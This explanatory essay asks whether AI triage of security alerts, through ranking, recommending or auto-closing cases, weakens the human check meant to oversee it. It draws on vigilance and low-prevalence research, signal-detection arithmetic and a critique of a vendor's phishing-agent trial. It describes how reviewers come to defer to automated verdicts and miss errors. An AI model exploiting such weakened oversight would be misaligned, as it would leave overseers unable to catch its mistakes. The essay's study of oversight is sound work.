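# Whether AI triage erodes the human oversight it is supposed to support

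## What is AI triage, and what is the human check meant to do?

AI triage is the automated sorting of alerts or cases. A system ranks them, recommends a verdict on each, or closes some without human review. Security teams use it on network alerts and hospitals use it on scans, to reduce the load on staff who have more to review than they can manage. Most designs keep a person in the process to confirm verdicts, examine a sample or take over difficult cases. The worry is that, because the system is usually right, this person will defer to it, watch it less closely or lose the ability to judge without it.

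Much of the recent argument concerns the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's networks and investigates security alerts.

### One alert, with and without AI

When an employee reports a suspicious email, the report becomes an alert in the SOC's queue. Without AI, an analyst, usually a junior one, opens the alert, reads the message and checks the sender, links and attachments. The analyst closes the alert if the email is harmless, or passes it to a more experienced colleague for a longer investigation if it might be part of an attack. *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025), a post on Microsoft's security blog, says that in most organisations more than 90% of reported emails are false alarms. Microsoft estimates that an analyst can need up to 30 minutes to establish that one such email is harmless, according to Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR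 Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations*.

The same email could instead go first to an AI system such as Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, which runs on large language models. According to Microsoft, the agent examines the evidence when the alert appears and classifies the email. If it classifies the email as malicious, the alert stays open for an analyst. If it classifies the email as harmless, it labels the alert a "false positive" and closes it. The agent records an explanation either way, and an analyst who disagrees can change the classification. But it closes the alerts for emails it classifies as harmless without waiting for an analyst, so human review of these cleared cases becomes optional.

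Analysts handle an alert differently when it points to a real attack. In November 2021 an attacker broke into a server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, at the University of Illinois, through a misconfigured database. Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed the case from the centre's records in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* The attacker connected at 03:42, downloaded three files two minutes later, and then used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords. The network monitor raised about 1,100 alerts, of which 1,069 came from a single run of login attempts. Analysts blocked traffic to and from the server, opened a ticket, confirmed that a download was malicious and suspended related servers. Forensic work was still under way on 23 December. If a person or a machine had closed all those alerts as routine scanning, the attacker would have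 kept access to the server.

### Why organisations introduce it

That attack was one of 11 successful ones that Yang and colleagues could compare with four years of the centre's network alerts. The centre had 115 million alerts in that time, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day, and nine people in its SOC. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack. The measurement is unusually good because the researchers had the logs themselves. But it comes from one research facility with a deliberately open network, and from 2020 an automatic system handled some of the alerts before anyone saw them.

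The number that reaches a person is usually far smaller, though the evidence for this comes mostly from surveys. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners. The median organisation receives roughly 100 alerts a day, and the average one leaves about 28% of them uninvestigated. A thorough investigation takes a median of about 45 minutes. As a crude estimate from those medians, investigating 100 alerts would take 75 hours of work a day, or more than nine analysts on eight-hour shifts. About 35% of the SOCs in the survey have fewer than ten full-time analysts in total. Sixty per cent of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to matter.

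Kohgadai works for Prophet Security, which sells AI triage, and the other surveys also come from vendors. Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* (2026) reports that 42% of alerts go uninvestigated, based on a survey of 300 professionals that the research firm Omdia carried out in mid-2025. The Ponemon Institute surveyed 649 practitioners for the vendor Crogl and found 4,330 alerts a day, with only 37% investigated, according to CIO Dive. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI adoption in SOCs, states that no standardized benchmark for alert volume exists. So the size of the backlog is uncertain by a factor of two or more. A backlog does seem to exist, though, so for a good share of alerts the realistic comparison is between AI triage and no investigation at all.

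### Three arrangements

In the mildest arrangement, the AI only reorders the queue, and an analyst still opens the alerts and makes the whole judgement from the evidence. But if a team has time for only 70 alerts out of 100, the bottom 30 are in effect closed without review because of their ranking. People who work from a ranked queue therefore also need to check some of the low-ranked alerts now and then. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ranking from filtering, in which software suppresses alerts before they reach the queue. Filtering an alert amounts to closing the case, because no analyst sees it.

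A stronger arrangement has the AI recommend a verdict that a person must confirm before the case closes. The person is supposed to notice when an output is wrong and decide whether to override it, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls error detection. This depends on whether the information shown to the analyst reveals the error, whether the analyst has the skill to recognise it, and whether an override has any effect. The paper also describes a more demanding aim, synergy, in which the person overrides bad outputs and leaves good ones alone so reliably that the pair does better than either would separately. Overrides don't help if the analyst reverses correct verdicts as often as wrong ones.

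In the third arrangement, the AI closes some cases alone. Analysts take the cases it leaves open, which is handover, and people review a sample of the closed cases afterwards, which is the spot check. A spot check can directly correct mistakes only in the sampled cases. Its main use is to show how often the AI goes wrong, so that somebody can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, and they call correcting a single output before it does harm real-time oversight. Proposals for people to spot-check AI monitors, which review the actions or outputs of other AI systems, rely on the same arrangement.

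Among teams that already run AI, Kohgadai found that 57% required a person to review every verdict before closure and 40% had senior analysts do spot checks, with some doing both; 5% had no formal process. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. The other 43% use them informally, and where nobody has designed a human check, it is hard to say what it is for.

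### How to measure a checker

Two rates describe how well a checker performs, whether it is a person or a machine. The hit rate is the share of harmful cases that it identifies, and the rest are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it calls harmful. Neither rate means much alone. For example, a checker that calls every case harmful has a perfect hit rate.

Both proportions depend on the checker's threshold, which is how much evidence it requires before calling a case harmful. A stricter requirement lowers false alarms and hits together. To separate the threshold from the ability to tell harmful from harmless, psychologists use a measure called d′ (d-prime):

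d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A checker who cannot discriminate has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so d′ is zero.

*SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that investigate security incidents, provides plausible numbers. It credits experienced human analysts with finding 85–90% of real attacks and rejecting 70–80% of false alarms. At the upper end, the hit rate is 0.90 and the false-alarm rate is 0.20, so d′ = 1.28 − (−0.84), or about 2.1. Suppose that after a year with AI triage the hit rate has dropped to 0.68. If the false-alarm rate has also fallen, to 0.05, d′ is still about 2.1 (0.47 + 1.64). The analysts can tell attacks from noise as well as before, but they now want more evidence before they raise an alarm. If the false-alarm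 rate has stayed at 0.20, d′ has fallen to about 1.3, and the analysts have become worse at telling the two apart. They miss the same number of attacks in both cases, but while a manager might fix the first problem by changing instructions or incentives, the second needs a different remedy.

The base rate is the share of cases in a stream that are truly harmful, and it depends on what counts as harmful. In the supercomputing centre's alerts, the base rate was 0.01% for successful attacks, but a further 27% of alerts reflected real attempts that failed. Another 49% were what Yang and colleagues call benign triggers, in which the rule correctly detected activity that the organisation had a legitimate reason to allow.

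When the base rate of attacks is low, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how detection rules change over time, traces this result to the researcher Stefan Axelsson. Suppose 10 of 100,000 alerts are attacks, and an AI has a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags about 10 attacks and 1,000 harmless alerts, so an analyst who opens a flagged case has roughly a one in a hundred chance of finding an attack. The 99,000 or so cleared cases contain an expected 0.1 attacks, or about one attack per million cases. An analyst who spot-checks the cleared cases therefore faces a base rate a hundred times lower than the original one, which was already low enough to make the work tedious.

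The same arithmetic makes some high scores nearly meaningless. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) scores AI triage partly on the share of dismissed alerts that are harmless. If one alert in 10,000 is an attack, a system that dismisses every alert scores 99.99% on that measure but catches no attacks. The measure therefore has to be read alongside the hit rate.

The base rate of real threats also affects how well people judge alarms. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which some participants trained on simulated alarms of which 52% were real threats, and others on alarms of which 12% were. Everyone then judged a set in which 32% were real. Those who had trained at the higher rate caught more of the real threats and raised fewer false alarms. If they had only been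 more willing to call an alarm real, both numbers would have risen, so the participants who had seen few real threats in training seem to have been less able to recognise them.

### Four failures that look alike

Security staff already expect over-reliance on AI to cause problems. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 SOC practitioners, who said they were worrying less about false alarms and more about missing attacks as they delegated more to language models. Crowley thinks an analyst who trusts a bad tool is a bigger risk than the tool itself. These are informed opinions, and neither study measured how often analysts miss attacks this way.

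"Over-reliance" also covers several things. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, a review of 48 articles, classifies complacency under automation bias, and ordinary usage is looser. Suppose an AI marks an attack as harmless, an analyst approves the verdict and the attacker gets in. Any of four failures could explain the approval.

| Failure | What it is | What would reveal it |
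|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Watching an automated system less closely than its error rate warrants | Analysts open fewer logs or examine fewer cases than the AI's known error rate calls for, including on days when the AI makes no mistake |
| Automation bias | Following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it | On matched cases, analysts err more often with a wrong verdict, or a missing flag, than with no AI at all |
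| Rubber-stamping | Approving a machine's output without an examination that could have led to a different decision | Approvals come faster than anyone could read the evidence, and continue when the evidence plainly contradicts the verdict |
| Deskilling | A fall in what people can do without the machine, caused by working with it | Unaided performance declines, and declines further than among similar people who worked without the AI |

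Automation bias, complacency and rubber-stamping can occur together, but each can also occur without the others. An analyst may read every log carefully and still let the AI's verdict settle a doubtful point, which is automation bias without complacency. Another may grow complacent and skim the logs for months, but if the AI makes no errors in that time, the outcomes won't reveal it. Rubber-stamping doesn't require misplaced trust, since an analyst with a quota of 200 approvals a shift may know that nobody is checking anything.

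SOCs can easily collect agreement rates, but these don't show whether analysts are properly checking the AI's verdicts. A team that approves 99.9% of verdicts may be rubber-stamping them, or it may be examining each one properly and working with an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. To tell which, somebody has to introduce seeded errors, which are cases where the right answer is known and the AI's answer is wrong.

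Deference appears when analysts use the AI, so deskilling needs a separate test of how they perform without it. A fair experiment would give analysts comparable cases, some with a wrong AI verdict on the screen and some with the verdict hidden. Analysts who fail only when they see the wrong verdict still have the skill and are deferring to the AI. If they fail on both sets of cases, the cause may be deskilling, or they may never have been good at the task. Establishing deskilling requires an earlier measurement of the same people, and preferably a comparison group that kept working without the AI.

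## Why do people check less carefully after a machine has checked?

Psychologists have studied two ways people become worse at checking when they work beside a reliable machine. People turn to other tasks when the machine seems to be working well, and they miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they are trying hard to find them. But checking less isn't always a failing, because an analyst could spend the time on something more likely to matter.

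### Attention goes to the other tasks

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the first experiment to measure how complacency affects performance. In four 30-minute sessions, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer, steering by hand and managing the fuel while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to notice those themselves. The share it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

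After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. The difference disappeared when monitoring was the only task. Participants then detected failures very efficiently with either routine, so they were able to see them. Boredom doesn't explain the result well either, since watching gauges is duller with no other task. More likely, steering and fuel management needed attention, and people took it from the task that a machine was already doing.

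The machine's predictability also seems to have mattered, apart from its accuracy. Some people in the constant condition had a routine that was always poor. If people watched in proportion to the error rate, those participants should have watched very closely.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the studies that followed and concluded that attention plays the central role. It found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. Automation bias also affects experts, and the review concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. This makes sense if the cause is competition for attention, because telling people to stay vigilant doesn't remove the competing work.

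A security analyst who has a queue of flagged alerts and is also responsible for the cleared cases is in much the same position as the participants who had to steer. So are people who supervise AI agents through tasks with many steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that these users pursue their own goal while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. The agent asks for approval so often that users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". It is a position paper that draws on earlier research, so it gives reasons to expect complacency in this setting but does not newly measure it.

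The simulator result applies most directly where the AI closes cases alone and a person is supposed to monitor it. If a person must confirm every verdict, someone at least sees each case, but whether they find an error depends partly on how rare errors are.

### People miss rare targets more often

In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Vision researchers call this the low-prevalence effect, because "prevalence" is their term for the base rate. Wolfe's group suggested that people end each search sooner after many correct answers of "nothing there".

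In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff started from the 2005 figures. They suspected that people often saw the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among pictures of toys, food, clothing and birds. Ten of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The ten without that key missed 10% of tools when half of the displays contained one, and 31% when 2% did. Those who could correct themselves missed 4% and 10% respectively, and nearly all of their corrections turned a miss into a hit. The remaining rise from 4% to 10% was not statistically significant, though a real effect of that size could easily go undetected with only ten people.

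The results also show that d′ can't be used to tell whether people had become stricter about reporting a tool or were answering "absent" too hastily, since both can produce the same hit and false-alarm rates. Without the correction key, false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.06% as tools became rarer, and the average rates give a d′ of about 3.7 in both conditions. (The second figure is rough because it depends on about six false alarms.) A constant d′ would normally mean that people could tell tools from other objects as well as before but had become stricter. Fleck and Mitroff instead think that many of them had noticed the tool and answered too fast.

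But haste can't be the whole explanation. If it were, people who nearly always see a target would start to answer "present" too quickly. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) put a target in 98% of simulated bags. False alarms rose, but the "present" answers didn't get faster, according to the summary quoted in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010). Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence changes both the threshold for calling an item a target and how long a person searches before giving up. Changing the prevalence didn't change d′.

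Eye-movement research supports the idea that people give up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of work on baggage screening, reports that people look directly at fewer objects in each bag as threats become rarer. But making them look longer has not solved the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts. For example, researchers imposed a delay before people could answer, and the low-prevalence effect persisted. Others used an eye tracker to show people which parts of the display they had not yet examined, but this didn't make the search more thorough or reduce the effect.

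Becker's group thinks that rarity also weakens guidance, the way a person's idea of the target draws their eyes towards things that resemble it. Their experiments support this. When known targets were mixed into the search, people found more of the rare targets without inspecting more items or lowering their threshold. An earlier paper, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, examined continuous monitoring, where people never give up on one display and move to the next. It attributes the effect there to activation thresholds, roughly how strongly something must resemble the target before it attracts attention. The balance between these causes probably varies with the task.

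The change in threshold is the most consistent finding. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a search with targets in 1–30% of trials and one with targets in 40–60%. People were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, with a standardised difference of 1.8, which is very large for psychology. Sensitivity (d′) did not reliably differ. The shift in threshold did not reliably differ for professionals (radiologists and security officers). The true effect is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the most extreme results and usable data were available for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

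This differs from the experiment on simulated intrusion alarms described earlier, in which people who had trained on few real threats became worse at telling threats from false alarms. The likely reason is that those participants were still learning what a threat looked like, whereas someone looking for a letter T already knows what a T looks like. New analysts who see very few attacks may therefore have both problems.

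### How far the effect carries over to real work

Most of these experiments used quick, simple displays. Fleck and Mitroff's participants answered in under three seconds on average, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubted that prevalence explains the cancers radiologists miss, and they cited a large laboratory study from 2003 that found it had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. By the same reasoning, an analyst who approves cleared alerts every few seconds is more like the participants in these experiments than an analyst who spends 45 minutes on an investigation.

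A later study in a working clinic did find the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. The readers in that session also knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers, so prevalence may not account for the whole gap. Still, of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to testing people doing their actual job.

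Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in threshold when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments on spotting cancerous blood cells in which low prevalence made both novices and experts stricter about calling a cell cancerous, but only if they received feedback. Studies in which people classify one item at a time without feedback have even found that people sometimes broaden their idea of a target as real examples become rarer.

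Security analysts rarely learn promptly whether an alert they closed was harmless, and judging an alert involves classification as well as search. The laboratory figures may therefore exaggerate how reluctant analysts become to call an alert suspicious. Some could instead call more doubtful alerts suspicious, which would produce more false alarms and fewer misses. The mammography result is a reason not to count on that, because radiologists in the clinic also don't find out after every scan whether they were right.

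### What triage does to the base rate

Suppose 10,000 alerts contain 100 attacks. The AI clears 9,000 and flags the other 1,000, which include 95 of the attacks. The table shows how the work changes, assuming each investigation takes 45 minutes, the median in Kohgadai's survey. The last column divides the time needed to investigate every alert in each group by the number of attacks in that group.

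| Group of alerts | Alerts | Attacks | Base rate | Investigation hours per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original queue | 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 75 |
| Flagged by the AI | 1,000 | 95 | About 1 in 11 | About 8 |
| Cleared by the AI | 9,000 | 5 | 1 in 1,800 | 1,350 |

Triage helps with the flagged alerts. Almost one in ten is now an attack, so an analyst sees real attacks more often and has more reason to keep looking. Among the cleared alerts, the base rate has fallen by a factor of 18, to about 0.06%. People search least effectively when attacks are this rare, and a better AI makes them rarer still. If it had caught 99 attacks and still cleared 9,000 alerts, the analyst would be looking for one attack in 9,000 alerts.

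Very few experiments test prevalence that low. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2–5% of trials. The best evidence for rarer targets comes from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in X-rayed luggage. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, used data from about 200 million trials of the game, a figure reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%.

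The cleared cases in the example fall well inside that lowest band. The comparison is loose. The rarity measured in the game was that of particular kinds of item, and players may have missed some because they had hardly ever seen them. Reviewers may miss unusual attacks and some cancers for the same reason. Mitroff and Biggs note that architectural distortion, a possible sign of breast cancer, appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms.

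Even an ideal checker would miss more attacks in the cleared cases. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, such a checker compares how likely the evidence would be if the case were harmful with how likely it would be if the case were harmless. It calls the case harmful when the ratio exceeds

β = (harmless cases ÷ harmful cases) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Suppose that a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. In the original queue there are 99 harmless alerts for each attack, so β is about 0.1. In the cleared cases there are 1,799, so β is about 1.8, and the checker requires evidence 18 times as strong. In the standard model behind d′, the hit rate is then

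hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − ln β/d′)

where Φ reverses the function z. With a d′ of 2.1, the figure worked out earlier for experienced analysts, the hit rate is 98% in the original queue and 78% in the cleared cases. The false-alarm rate falls from 52% to 9%. Nobody in this calculation is tired or inattentive. If the checker went through all 9,000 cleared cases, it would find about four of the five attacks and raise more than 800 false alarms.

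The assumption that d′ stays at 2.1 is probably optimistic. The AI mistook the five remaining attacks for harmless activity, and they will tend to look harmless to the analyst too if the analyst relies on the same evidence. An analyst who can consult something the AI didn't see, such as by phoning the employee whose account triggered the alert, has a better chance of recognizing them.

### When checking less is reasonable

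*Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance*, an article on decisions in visual search, describes stopping a search as a trade-off between saving time and possibly missing targets. Evans and colleagues thought that demanding more evidence for improbable things is usually adaptive, even though it seems to cause trouble in cancer screening. On this view, people who check a reliable machine less are responding sensibly to what they know about it.

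The arithmetic supports this up to a point. A check is worth making if

p × h × L > c

where p is the probability that the case is harmful, h is the chance that the check would reveal it, L is the loss that this would prevent, and c is the cost of the check. In the example, an analyst who never made a mistake would need about eight hours to find an attack among the flagged alerts and 1,350 hours to find one among the cleared cases. A team with a backlog should clearly investigate the flagged alerts first. If no time is left, it may be right to leave most of the cleared cases unread. That isn't complacency if closer checking would cost more than it saved.

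For the same reason, a fall in checking doesn't prove that people have become complacent. In the flight simulation, participants with the constant routine missed more failures, but that doesn't show they watched too little unless we know how serious a missed malfunction was compared with a lapse in steering or fuel management. The defence of reduced checking is serious, but it assumes that people know roughly how reliable the machine is, find out when it gets worse, and weigh the losses correctly. In security work all of these assumptions are doubtful.

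It is hard to judge the AI's reliability from the cases it clears, because the share that is harmless barely changes when the AI gets worse. If the hit rate in the example fell from 95% to 80% and the AI still cleared 9,000 alerts, those alerts would include 20 attacks instead of 5, but the harmless share would fall only from 99.94% to about 99.8%. A team that read 100 cleared cases a week would find no attacks in most weeks, before or after the change. Years of good experience with the system could therefore leave a team wrongly confident in it.

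People also get little feedback about the attacks they miss. An analyst who spends an afternoon on a wrongly flagged email knows the time was wasted, but an attack in a cleared case may come to light months later or never. Because the time saved by not checking is obvious the same day, people learn how much time checking takes well before they learn that it was necessary, if they ever do. More feedback would not necessarily help. Frequent confirmation that cases were harmless seems to make people more reluctant to report a threat, while Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which feedback that exaggerated the number of misses made people too willing to report cancer. People who go long enough without practice may also become less able to judge the cases they do check.

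The size of the loss also matters. In the example, 1,350 hours is about 34 working weeks for one analyst. If a successful attack would cost the organisation more than that, the formula favours investigating every cleared case, provided the investigations are good enough to find the attacks. People do respond to stakes, but perhaps not enough. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but when reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect. In most organisations, the analyst also doesn't bear the cost of a breach. If managers judge analysts by the number of alerts they close in a shift, an analyst can reasonably decide to check far less than the employer would want.

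## What have trials with security analysts found?

Most of the evidence comes from students, radiologists and baggage screeners, but a few recent studies have tested AI assistance on security staff. In the most informative one, researchers deliberately gave analysts some wrong verdicts and counted how many they caught. None of the studies followed analysts working with AI for much longer than four months, so they provide evidence about deference, not lost skill.

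### Microsoft's phishing trial

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a trial of the Microsoft agent that classifies suspicious emails reported by employees. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent and ran the trial. The 167 participants were professional security analysts from outside the company. Each judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported, using a folder of screenshots, message text, links and attachments that had been made safe. They labeled each email "malicious" or "not malicious" and could not return to earlier emails.

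Bono randomly divided the analysts into three groups. The 52 in the control group saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. The 56 in the "aware" group first saw the emails that the agent had flagged as malicious, and they got its verdict and a short explanation for every email. The 59 in the "blind" group saw the emails in the same order but saw no verdicts and didn't know that an AI had sorted the queue.

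The emails came from a set of 93, of which expert graders had judged 11 malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create the seeded errors. To make the agent appear to have cleared an attack, Bono changed its verdict to "not malicious" and attached an explanation written for a similar harmless email. For example, an attack that imitated a Microsoft 365 message received the explanation for a genuine one. Each analyst's queue contained four attacks that the agent had flagged, 19 harmless emails that it had cleared, and two seeded errors, one an attack shown as cleared and the other a harmless email shown as flagged.

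The aware group read in the instructions that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were about 80% correct and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95% correct, which matched the queue exactly. Analysts earned between $35 and $85 for a good-faith effort, depending on both speed and accuracy. They scored four points for each attack they identified correctly and one for each harmless email.

| Type of email | Control group called it malicious | Aware group called it malicious |
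|---|---|---|
| Attack that the agent flagged | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless email that the agent flagged by mistake | 48% | 54% |
| Harmless email that the agent cleared | 35% | 14% |
| Attack that the agent cleared by mistake | 83% | 54% |

Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, and the figures support this. The aware group rejected 46% of the wrong verdicts and 12% of the correct ones. It also spent about 53% longer than the control group on malicious emails. On flagged emails, neither difference from the control group was statistically significant. But each analyst saw only one harmless email with a wrong "malicious" verdict, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points.

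The result for cleared emails is much worse. The aware group missed 46% of the attacks that the agent had apparently cleared (about 26 of 56 analysts), while the control group missed 17% of the same kind of attack (about 9 of 52). The samples are small, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 points, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

This is automation bias, but it doesn't look like rubber-stamping. Analysts in the aware group spent an average of 1.8 minutes on each harmless email, so they were presumably examining them. The control group averaged 2.4 minutes, and the difference was not significant. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they match its totals only if they are minutes.)

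The order of the emails could also explain part of the difference. Aware analysts always saw the five flagged emails first, then the 20 cleared ones, of which 19 were harmless. The experiments on rare targets showed that a run like that can make people less willing to report a threat, even without a machine's verdict. The blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its results could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts. Bono uses that group to divide up the gain in productivity but publishes no accuracy figures for it by type of email, in the main text or the appendix. The verdict seems the likelier cause of most of the difference, since 20 emails is a short run, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

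### The cost of closing cleared emails unseen

Bono argues from these results that analysts should review only the emails the agent flags, which is how the product works. Analysts mostly agree with the agent about the emails it clears, so on this argument reviewing those takes time and adds little protection.

Agreement is the wrong measure of the benefit of review, just as it is for detecting rubber-stamping. The benefit depends on how many of the agent's missed attacks the reviewer catches. The aware group caught 54% of them, compared with none if nobody opens the cleared emails.

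The size of the loss depends on the agent's own hit rate, R. Using the aware group's results, the share of all attacks caught is

reviewing everything: 0.88R + 0.54(1 − R)

reviewing only flagged emails: 0.88R

The table shows this calculation for three hit rates. It uses group averages and assumes that analysts would behave the same way whatever the agent's accuracy. The times are for the trial's queue of 25 emails.

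| Who reviews what | Attacks caught if the agent's hit rate is 80% | 90% | 100% | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided analysts review everything | 82% | 82% | 82% | About 57 minutes |
| Aided analysts review everything | 81% | 85% | 88% | About 50 minutes |
| Aided analysts review only flagged emails | 70% | 79% | 88% | About 15 minutes |

If the agent catches 80% of attacks and no analyst reviews the emails it clears, about 11 percentage points fewer attacks are caught than if aided analysts review every email. Skipping that review matches the performance of unaided analysts only when the agent catches at least about 93% of attacks.

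Bono chose the 80% figure because it was close to what Microsoft had measured internally on large samples before the agent's general release. The most prominent results are instead based on the assumption that the agent makes no mistakes, as it made none on the 93 emails. But those emails included only 11 attacks, and a system that catches 80% of attacks would catch all 11 about one time in twelve.

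With the perfect agent, aided analysts who reviewed only flagged emails found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. Their F1 score, which combines the hit rate with precision (the share of "malicious" calls that are correct), was 77% higher. If the agent is right 80% of the time, the figures fall to 5 times and 48%. Much of the improvement in F1 follows from the design, because an analyst who never sees a cleared email can't wrongly call it malicious.

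Bono reports no statistically significant loss in the hit rate at 80% accuracy and infers that the gain in productivity does not reduce protection. The average hit rates in the paper are 79% for the control group and 70% for aided analysts who review only flagged emails, a difference of nine points. Adjusting for the analysts' experience reduces the estimated loss to four points, which is a puzzlingly large change. Analysts with less than a year's experience had hit rates eight or nine points higher than the rest, and they made up 20% of the aware group and 31% of the control group. This imbalance would account for only about one point of the five-point reduction.

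Even the adjusted estimate doesn't show that protection is unaffected. The published p-value of 0.497 implies a margin of error from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 8. The trial was too small to determine whether the hit rate would stay within roughly three points of the manual figure, which was one of its stated questions.

A team still has to weigh the extra attacks found against the time spent reviewing cleared emails. An aided analyst spent about 35 minutes on the 20 cleared emails and found an average of 0.54 extra attacks, or one for every 65 minutes of work. Among the flagged emails, an analyst found an attack about every four minutes. Attacks were also more common in the trial than in Microsoft's live reports, where about 12% of emails were malicious. If 12% of emails were malicious, an agent that caught 80% of attacks would leave roughly one attack in every 37 cleared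 emails, and finding one would take about two hours. The reviewer would also raise about nine false alarms for each attack found. If each false alarm took half an hour to resolve, the total would be nearly seven hours per attack.

Whether the benefit justifies a working day depends on what the attack would have done. The employee who reported the email already suspected it, so most of the benefit probably comes from protecting colleagues who received the same message and didn't report it.

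The test probably overstates how well review works, because the seeded errors were attacks the agent had recognised. Analysts would probably catch fewer than 54% of the attacks that fool it. However, the control group, which saw no verdicts, caught 83% of the seeded attacks. If analysts did as well on cleared emails with the verdict hidden, and kept the agent's help on flagged ones, they would catch about 87% of all attacks with an agent that detects 80%. They would also wrongly suspect 35% of the harmless cleared emails instead of 14%.

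Microsoft has since begun extending the agent, in preview, to some identity and cloud alerts, and cites controlled evaluations of the phishing agent in support. In the phishing trial, all the evidence for an email was in one folder. Analysts often have to search several systems to investigate an unusual login, so it isn't clear that they would catch the same share of the agent's errors in those cases.

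### A stricter threshold more than worse judgement

Comparing d′ for the cleared emails helps to show whether the agent's verdict impaired the analysts' judgement or only raised their threshold:

control group: d′ = z(0.83) − z(0.35) = 0.95 + 0.39 ≈ 1.34

aware group: d′ = z(0.54) − z(0.14) = 0.10 + 1.08 ≈ 1.18

d′ fell by only 0.16, while false alarms fell from 35% to 14%. The threshold, which is minus the average of the two z values, rose from −0.28 to 0.49, or nearly 0.8 standard deviations. The aware group seem to have been nearly as able to tell the emails apart as the control group, but much less willing to call a cleared email malicious.

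These figures are group averages, and individual analysts may have differed a lot. With one seeded attack per analyst, a real fall of half a point in d′ could also have gone unnoticed. Hasty answers can also look like a stricter threshold, as in Fleck and Mitroff's toy-and-tool experiment. A mistaken keypress is unlikely when people take minutes over each email, but an analyst who stopped investigating once the agent's explanation seemed plausible would produce much the same figures.

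The shift was also sensible under the trial's own scoring. For 20 cleared emails, the aware group's accuracy would earn about 18.5 points and the control group's about 15.7. Aware analysts correctly left four more harmless emails alone but missed an extra 0.29 of an attack. That is worthwhile unless missing an attack is about 14 times as bad as raising a false alarm, and the scoring made it only four times as bad. The standard model behind d′ implies that someone with the control group's ability who wanted only to maximise points on those emails should have caught just 31% of the attacks, so the aware group were more suspicious than they needed to be to maximise their score.

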